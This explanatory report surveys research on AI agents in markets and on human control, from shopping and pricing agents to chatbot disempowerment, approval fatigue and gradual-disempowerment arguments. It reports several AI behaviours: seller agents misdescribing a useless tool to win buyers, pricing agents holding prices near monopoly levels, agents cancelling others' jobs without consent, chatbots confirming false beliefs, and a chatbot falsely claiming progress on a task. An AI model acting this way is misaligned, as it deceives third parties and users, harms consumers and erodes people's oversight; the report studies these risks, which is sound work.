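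The newer models that Li and colleagues tested show the opposite trend. In their steered general-retail shop, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90% at high effort. Agents may first become competent enough to reach the traps and later competent enough to avoid them, but the studies used different tricks and scoring, so this explanation is uncertain.

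Better software around the model helped too. Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking its decision before paying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large shop from 0 to 80%, while the same advice given as ordinary instructions raised it to only 13.3%. In the general-retail shop, the method took 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing, and it did little for a smaller open model, which reached 4.2%. Shoppers with cheap agents could therefore remain easy to steer after shoppers with better agents no longer are, much as the Haiku users in Anthropic's market got worse prices.

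### Sellers' agents that exaggerate

The shops in those tests gave accurate information. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the seller's agent writes the product description and the buyer's agent has no other information. The products were data tools, small programs that look up information on sites such as Amazon. An AI agent that needs an item's rating can choose such a tool from an online store, and its user pays each time the agent uses it.

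The researchers took ten popular tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from a real store. For each platform, they wrote 360 questions, covering 12 facts about each of 30 products or accounts. They ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew in advance which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four of the ten could answer none, although all ten were described as Amazon data tools. A buyer who chose at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, while one who always chose correctly would have succeeded 98% of the time.

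In each round, a buyer's agent read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each and picked a tool for each question. Between rounds, each seller's agent could rewrite its own tool's description after seeing a real sample of the tool's output, all rival descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions did not mention honesty or exaggeration. Tang and colleagues ran 19 rounds of rewriting, with five different models as sellers and two as buyers.

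With all five seller models, the descriptions came to list more and more features, including some that the tools did not reliably deliver. The researchers call this toolflation, by analogy with inflation, because each claim is worth less as claims multiply. How far it went depended on the model. The table shows the results for Amazon at the end of the experiment, with ranges covering the two buyer models:

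| Who wrote the descriptions | Choices that went to the most capable tool (average) | Questions the buyer's tool could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The human vendors, at the start | 63% | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% |

With the first four models, buyers did about as well as before, and often better. Sellers mostly added mentions of features their tools really had, which helped buyers match tools to questions. The most capable tool often lost customers, but those customers went to other tools that worked. Buyers' success also held up on Instagram with these four models.

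With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the features in a typical description were missing from the sample output that its own agent had seen. The agents also copied the wording of the most popular listings until the descriptions were nearly identical. Buyers' agents then had little basis for choosing between tools and picked the first one listed for 61 to 79% of the questions. Because the order was random, their success rate fell almost to chance. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

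One of the Amazon tools, a database of sellers' contact details, could answer none of the questions. At first its agent described it accurately, and no buyer chose it. From the fourth round, the agent presented it as a tool for product data, copying the opening sentence and feature list of its successful rivals, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice returned to an accurate description, and each time sales stopped until it copied its rivals again. When the other four models marketed this tool to the same buyer, they ended up describing it as a seller database and sold nothing.

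No vendor in this market would have asked for a false description, and the people whose agents were buying would not have seen one. A user would only know that her agent had paid for a tool and come back without an answer. She is a third party to the seller's agent, which never communicates with her. Tang and colleagues point out that most honesty tests check whether a model is truthful with the person it is talking to. A seller's agent could pass such a test by being entirely honest with its vendor, even if it misled everyone who read the listing.

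El and Zou saw deception rise only after they trained their models on customers' choices. In this experiment, competition under a neutral instruction was enough to produce deception without any training. The instruction still mattered. In a shorter run, telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools returned raised buyers' success from 41% to 94%. Telling them instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered it to 30%. But the vendor writes these instructions, and a vendor whose tool can't answer the questions has little reason to ask for accuracy.

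The market was also harder for buyers than a real one. Buyers could not see vendors' names, usage figures or prices, and they didn't remember which tools had failed them on earlier questions. All ten sellers in a market used the same model. A store that showed each tool's record of successful answers would give buyers more reliable information than the description does. The experiment shows that a seller model's honesty can determine whether descriptions are useful to buyers, but because of these differences it doesn't predict how badly real stores will be affected.

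### High prices without an agreement

The tools in that experiment all cost the same. When agents also set prices, customers face another risk. Prices above the competitive level can arise between learning or AI-based algorithms even though nobody designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that economists call this *autonomous algorithmic collusion*.

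In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. They told each agent in ordinary language to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and the instructions did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price cuts. Prices soon rose above the competitive level and stayed there. The result also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the original experiments.

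Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Prices were higher, and profits were close to those of a monopoly, when the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. A manager could easily write the first version without intending to fix prices.

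To find out why this happened, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with passages that warned against starting a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid a price war was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices for several rounds, as a cartel might do to discourage undercutting among its members.

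Competing firms may buy their agents from different suppliers, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four firms with the same or different models. Lee measured how far profits had moved from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if all four firms acted as a single monopoly. A Δ of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33 and gave each firm a profit of about 0.08, while the monopoly price was 2.05 and gave about 0.20. Customers could refuse to buy, and about 2% did so at the competitive price and 24% at the monopoly price, so high prices harmed people who went without as well as those who paid.

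| Models running the four firms | Average Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left and profits fell, not because customers got a bargain. A market with one firm per model stayed close to competitive prices on average, but the mixture of Gemini and Claude was the most profitable, so having several suppliers does not guarantee competition. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at the lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

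Whether this is collusion in the usual sense is debatable. A cartel holds together because its members expect punishment if they cut prices. Once Lee's Claude and Gemini agents had settled on a price, they responded to a rival's new undercut with their own cut only about one time in five. Some of the Gemini markets stayed at the price all four firms had opened with. Research on older learning algorithms has also shown that high prices can arise without any coordination when the algorithms fail to try lower ones. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters in court because competition law generally requires an agreement.

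Some evidence comes from real markets, although it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that in areas with two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Companies are now starting to use language models for pricing too. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. This shows that companies are interested, but not that fares have risen as a result.

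Platforms and sellers might also work against the buyer without any agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which the two sides separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, in ways that happen to reinforce each other. For example, a marketplace could learn to put certain listings first while sellers learn which words make an agent choose them. The combined effect would harm the shopper, but an investigator would find no conspiracy.

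### When everyone brings an agent

People's agents can interfere with one another even when no seller is trying to take advantage. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied situations in which several people want something from the same limited resource. They compared giving each person a separate agent with using a single agent, called a coordinator, to handle everyone's requests. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the coordinator generally produced better results for the group.

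In one setting, up to 16 people shared a food order or holiday booking, and one of them made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The person's agent nearly always passed the request on, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placing the order checked out before reading the message. In at least 65% of runs, at least one agent also changed the order against the person's request, for example by removing the dish she had asked for.

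Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where each patient with an urgent problem had an agent. A case counted as a success if the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic found a new slot for whoever had to move. When patients' details arrived over several calls, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70.2% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the coordinator. The difference was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 56.9% for separate agents and 92.6% for the coordinator. Missing information was only part of the problem, because in most of the cases where the Opus agents failed, at least one agent had all the facts but the patient still did not get an appointment in time.

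In a third setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent, on average between about four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall. A good result for the group can therefore hide that one person's agent has overruled another person.

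These are simulations with invented users. AI judges decided what counted as consent, and nobody had checked those judges against human judgement. Better instructions and rules prevented many of the failures. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call, success with Opus 5 rose to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the shared orders, 73.1% of the Opus runs that had failed before succeeded when a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without the rule. But someone has to own the booking system to impose such rules, and agents that meet on the open web may have no common owner.

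Similar agents can also all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents running on Gemini completed an average of 5.04 of eight possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, but was only 5.50 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to make different choices. If most shoppers rely on the same few models, their agents could all try to get the same appointment or discount while other options go unused.

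A coordinator avoids much of this because it has access to all the requests at once. But it cannot act solely in any one person's interest. When there are too few appointments, whoever writes its instructions decides whose appointment gets moved.

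## Do people keep control of decisions they hand to AI?

Companies often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. That person would have formal authority, the right to say yes or no, but might not have real influence, which is how much the outcome depends on what they think.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and an AI system ranks them and puts 20 on a shortlist. A recruiter reads those 20 applications and invites five people to interview. Of the 395 people turned down, the system rejected 380, and the recruiter never opened their applications. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), company executive Tony Bader argues that a final signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. When the deadline is close and the recommendation is clear, disagreeing takes extra work, so people get used to accepting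 what the system proposes.

*BiasLab* (2026) describes some experimental evidence of such deference, from a study in which people chose job candidates with advice from a racially biased AI system. They picked the candidates the system favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without the advice chose from all groups equally often.

A recruiter who resists the advice can still miss a bias in how the system compiled the list. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu (2025) found that language models favor CVs they wrote. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The recruiter would see 20 good candidates and have no sign that equally good ones were missing.

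### Measuring disempowerment in real conversations

People also hand private decisions to AI, such as whether to leave a partner or how to answer a hurtful message. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

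They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions conflict with her own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when she doesn't really believe that. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position because she is short of time.

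A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of disempowerment that a conversation creates. They compare it to a patient's visit to a doctor, who controls her access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether she is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what she would consider in her interest.

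To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations' potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe, and summarised groups of similar conversations. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the models also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who regretted sending a message or acted on a false belief.

| Form of distortion | What creates the potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs of actual distortion |
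|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms doubtful beliefs or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves decisions that depend on her values to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300.

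The risk also depended heavily on the subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was less than 1%.

Chatbots distorted users' view of reality more often by emphatically confirming their suspicions than by making things up, which was rare. Users then built on the answers, and in some conversations this continued until ordinary technical glitches were taken as proof of a surveillance plot. With value judgements, users typically asked whether they or someone else was in the wrong, and the chatbot judged the other person based only on the user's account. With actions, chatbots often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Some users regretted this immediately, and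 one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me".

The figures for potential may overstate the problem, because a chatbot that correctly tells someone her partner is abusive can still count as a moral arbiter. The figures for actual distortion probably understate it, because people who come to regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and people with false beliefs usually don't know they have them. The model's ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error is enough to rate a moderate case as severe.

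### Approval ratings and the rise over time

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up. Approval was above average even when users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. A company that relies on ratings could therefore miss false beliefs that its users are grateful for, even if it learns about messages they regret sending.

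The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. On these prompts, the usual training signal neither strongly encouraged disempowering replies nor reduced them.

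In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump, and the rise continued over several months. People also discussed high-risk subjects more often, but that can't fully explain the rise because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people give ratings to complain about them, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

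All of this evidence comes from Claude.ai, a general assistant that people consulted for their own purposes. A retailer's agent has a sales target, which creates an incentive to mislead that Claude.ai lacked, but shoppers seldom ask it for advice on serious personal decisions, such as whether to end a marriage. The rates could therefore be higher or lower for company agents. The study also rated each conversation separately, so it couldn't track whether anyone's dependence grew over time.

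### Why it is hard to supervise an agent

Chatbot users read an answer before acting on it, but an AI agent acts for its users, who must decide which actions to allow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the abilities people need to make these decisions.

They argue that the user has to do her own task while also checking the agent's plans, its choice of tools and its results, which appear faster than she can read them. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests she stops paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Because she usually sees the agent's proposal before forming a view of her own, she is also more likely to agree with it.

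Over time, the operator of an automated system does less of the work herself and loses practice and a sense of what is going on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator only the rare and difficult failures while giving her less of the experience she needs to handle them.

Mitchell and colleagues also predict a feedback loop if a developer treats approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them. A tired user would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The retrained agent would then produce more of these, making careful checking even less likely. In the terms used earlier, the agent would have an influence incentive, because it would earn more reward from a less attentive user. The paper does not document a case of this happening.

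Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and a log of approvals looks the same in both cases.

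An experiment can test whether people keep control by including actions they ought to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions as the agent worked blocked about 60% of the requests that went beyond their task and allowed the rest. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up, even though writing rules seems a natural way to avoid fatigue.

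Anthropic has made "auto mode", which interrupts the user less, the default on most of its plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since business teams that adopted the mode completed about 25% more code changes. But the result is plausible if the alternative is a person clicking "yes" without reading. If it is correct, asking for fewer approvals can make an agent safer, even though the user then decides less of what the agent does.

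People do not necessarily become passive when they stop approving each step. An Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users let Claude Code work alone for longer but also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. This supports the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The interruptions show that some users do adapt, but programmers can run the code to see whether it works, while a traveller has no comparable way to test whether an agent has found the best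 hotel.

### Does relying on AI weaken skill?

People's ability to catch an agent's mistakes also depends on whether they can still do the work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how using AI affects people's later unaided work in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had an AI assistant that already had each solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

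That gap was probably inflated. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not weak participants who had copied answers from the assistant. A second trial, with 667 people, instead excluded those who couldn't do fractions on a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

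How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| Group in the second trial | Later problems solved | Later problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had the assistant but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the assistant | 77% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, which paid the same however many problems they solved. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that later performance on logic puzzles depended more on how much people continued to reason for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

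These experiments measured performance minutes after the help ended, so they can't show a lasting loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several longer studies. In one, by Bastani and others, unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' maths practice but lowered their results when they later worked without it, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. Another study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Those who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. They were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between the students may have contributed.

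The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that helps spot adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), experienced doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why researchers dispute this result. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain how doctors came to depend on it.

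People can lose a skill and still keep control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but use satellite navigation to get where they want to go. The loss matters more when people need the skill to check the machine. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less able to notice one that the AI misses.

### Workers who supervise software, and software that supervises workers

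Many employees don't choose whether to hand over their work. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied how more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. Where companies deployed it, workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. At one insurer, field staff used to search manuals and regulations to judge the risk of a property. The company wanted them to review information that an AI tool had gathered and summarised. Some customer service staff now oversee a bot's conversations rather than talk to customers themselves.

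Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Supervising automated systems can be skilled, well-paid work, as it is for nuclear plant operators, or tedious checking, as it is for many people who tend factory machines. They conclude that employers have considerable freedom to decide which kind of job they create. Workers often had some freedom too, especially when a company gave them a general tool and let them find their own uses for it. They had none when a supplier added AI features to software the company already used. Companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the study, and the researchers regarded them as a gradual extension of older office automation. They expect agents to handle work that is less routine, which demands more of the people supervising them.

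One financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less. When an AI tool drafts a client proposal from old documents, nobody has to ask colleagues for their expertise, and newer staff lose a chance to learn from them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, which could add to this problem. If companies are mostly hiring fewer beginners, they will later have fewer people who learned the work well enough to check it. The interviews cover only Anthropic's customers, who may not be typical.

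In algorithmic management, software assigns people's work, sets its pace or pay, and scores the results. Ride-hailing and delivery apps have long worked this way. A courier can refuse a delivery, but refusing doesn't change the rule that assigns deliveries, and it may affect which ones the app offers next. Couriers fit the definition of a passive input more closely than the insurer's field staff, who can at least reject the AI tool's output.

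An AI agent could also hire people itself, through an online marketplace for small jobs, to do things that software can't, such as photographing a shopfront or collecting a parcel. The worker would see one small task but might not know its purpose or which company the agent acts for. A human manager can hide the same things, but a worker can usually ask a manager questions and hold that person responsible for the answers.

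Even attempts to improve oversight can turn into algorithmic management. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each approval and planting errors to see whether they catch them. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know the software is timing them may also learn to wait a few seconds before clicking "approve".

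### People who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day, however, report having more control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. It defines agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around you. Participants recorded examples of their AI use, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

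Most said that AI had increased their agency, usually in more than one way. They reported completing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, understanding their feelings better or communicating more easily. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions. One parent in Singapore had known nothing about support for autistic children, and used AI to learn enough to judge whether the clinicians were any good. A woman who used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings said this had led to higher pay and more respect from her male colleagues.

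Participants valued these gains more than reliability. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly told her that it was preparing an investor presentation, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she said had helped her leave a religious cult.

People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. One woman, who had recently lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called the chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with secure lives tended to use AI for narrower purposes and reported smaller gains, or none. Participants with little confidence in their own judgement sometimes blamed themselves when the chatbot failed, or came to think its writing was better than anything they could produce.

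This complicates the findings from Claude.ai, where vulnerable users had higher rates of disempowerment potential. A conversation in which a lonely person asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner might count as a risk in that study and a gain in this one, and both descriptions could be accurate. To know whether she gained control, a researcher would need to find out whether she still endorsed the decision months later, and neither study measured that.

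Beacock and colleagues call the gains "perceived", and some may be illusory or consist of confidence without any new ability. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. The sample was small and consisted of enthusiastic users, most of whom used ordinary chatbots rather than agents. Some participants worried that they were becoming less capable. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. People who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. One German participant described a "feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society.

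### When handing over a decision adds control

The studies suggest that delegation adds to people's control when it helps them reach a goal they chose and leaves them able to judge the result. The parent in Singapore handed over the research but used the findings to question experts, and so gained influence over the son's care. The students who used a guiding tutor kept most of the skill they needed to notice a wrong answer. Delegation is riskier when the agent also controls the information its user would need to evaluate it, as the recruiter's system does. It is also riskier when the user sees the result only after it is final, as in Anthropic's office market, where agents closed deals without sign-off.

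The recruiter could regain some influence without giving up the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, so she could write down what she is looking for before she opens the ranking. She could also read 20 of the 380 rejected applications, chosen at random, to check what the system is discarding. Both steps take up time that her employer bought the system to save, and there is early evidence that people dislike tools that make them think first. Bader adds that disagreement has to be practical. If she must justify every departure from the ranking but doesn't have to justify following it, she will probably follow it.

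## Would institutions still serve people they no longer need?

A recruiter who accepts an AI system's ranking gives up influence over one shortlist. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that if employers, publishers and governments everywhere made similar choices, each for sensible reasons, the combined loss of influence could become permanent.

Institutions have practical reasons to treat people well. A retailer can't ship washing machines without warehouse staff, so it has to pay them and avoid making them ill. A government that relies on income tax does better if its citizens are educated and employed. Many managers and ministers also care about people, but these reasons would hold even if none of them did. The practical reasons would disappear if AI could do the work better and more cheaply.

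### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Large institutions such as markets and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
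3. If AI replaces that work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to support themselves.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions depend on them. It is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it. Explicit control often relies on the same dependence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the shop needs those customers. Workers whose jobs AI could do would keep the right to strike, but striking would put little pressure on their employer.

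Competition drives companies to replace people with AI, even if nobody wants the overall result. A retailer that keeps its human staff out of loyalty will have higher costs than a rival that replaces them, and may eventually lose its customers to that rival. Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. The argument here concerns AI that could do most of those tasks too, which today's AI can't yet do.

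The claim that institutions treat people well because they depend on them is only partly convincing. Slave owners depended on slaves and treated them terribly. Most rich countries support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work. Defenders of the claim can answer that pensioners vote and live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. But then dependence is only one of several protections, along with law, votes and family ties, and defenders have to show that the others would fail without it.

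### Christiano's earlier version

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like*. He begins by arguing that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping her work out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies.

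Christiano expects measures such as profits and complaint counts to drift away from what people care about, an outcome he calls "going out with a whimper". Companies would increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, much as a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to please users without helping them. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing their money was changing the world. People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

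Christiano attributes this to a failure to align AI systems with their operators' intentions. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could lose influence once institutions no longer depend on them, even if each system did what its operator wanted. Christiano's second scenario, "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require such systems.

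### The economy

People influence the economy by working and by spending their wages on what companies make. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would ordinary households' share of total spending. The washing-machine retailer might earn more by selling cooling equipment to data centres than by selling to families. It would then have less reason to consider families, even if it did not mistreat them.

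A smaller share doesn't have to mean less money. Relative disempowerment means that people control a smaller part of the economy than before. Absolute disempowerment means that they can obtain less than before, in the worst case too little to live on. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy grows tenfold while the share directed by human spending falls from 70% to 10%:

| | Before | After |
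|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share directed by human spending | 70% | 10% |
| Human spending | 70 | 100 |
| All other spending | 30 | 900 |

Human spending rises by 43%, so people are better off in absolute terms even though they have lost most of their relative influence. They would spend less than at the start only if their share of total spending fell below 7%.

Relative losses can turn into absolute ones where supply is fixed. For example, a richer economy can't make much more farmland. Suppose both groups spend the same fraction of their money on land before and after the change. The price then rises tenfold, while people spend only 43% more on it, so they can afford only a seventh of the land they had. They could have cheap gadgets and medicine and still struggle to pay for food or somewhere to live. How likely this is depends on how much land and energy an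 AI-run economy would use, and on whether laws reserve some of both for people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the milder outcome as a serious loss too. People might remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. They would then be passive inputs at best, and perhaps not even that.

### Living from capital

The main objection to the economic argument is that wages are not people's only source of income. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if AI systems do all the work and earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition does not obviously push AI towards owning anything either, because an investor can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

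Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects they would keep little. Companies could make more copies as fast as they could build the computers, and competition between the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax whatever remained. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, suggests such a tax might distort the economy less than taxing people does. High taxes can lead people to choose leisure over work, but AI systems may have no use for leisure.

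Kulveit replied under Davidson's essay that this makes people depend more on things they don't control. One difficulty is owning the right assets during rapid technological change, when the most valuable companies may be new or private. A co-author of the paper added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter objected that the same rules would also bar most AI systems from investing, so the rules would shift wealth between people rather than from people to machines. Davidson agreed that they would favour people with access to these investments.

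Property also depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson says this is already true, but losing property would be more serious in an economy without wages. The co-author gives the example of someone who loses her savings but can still live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Kulveit's third reply is that people can own something in name only. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in the taxes and could spend the revenue. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say over the money. Shareholders of a company that AI runs could end up in a similar position, like Christiano's investors. The example shows that people can lose control of what they own in name,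 but it doesn't explain why AI would stop paying dividends to owners who wanted them.

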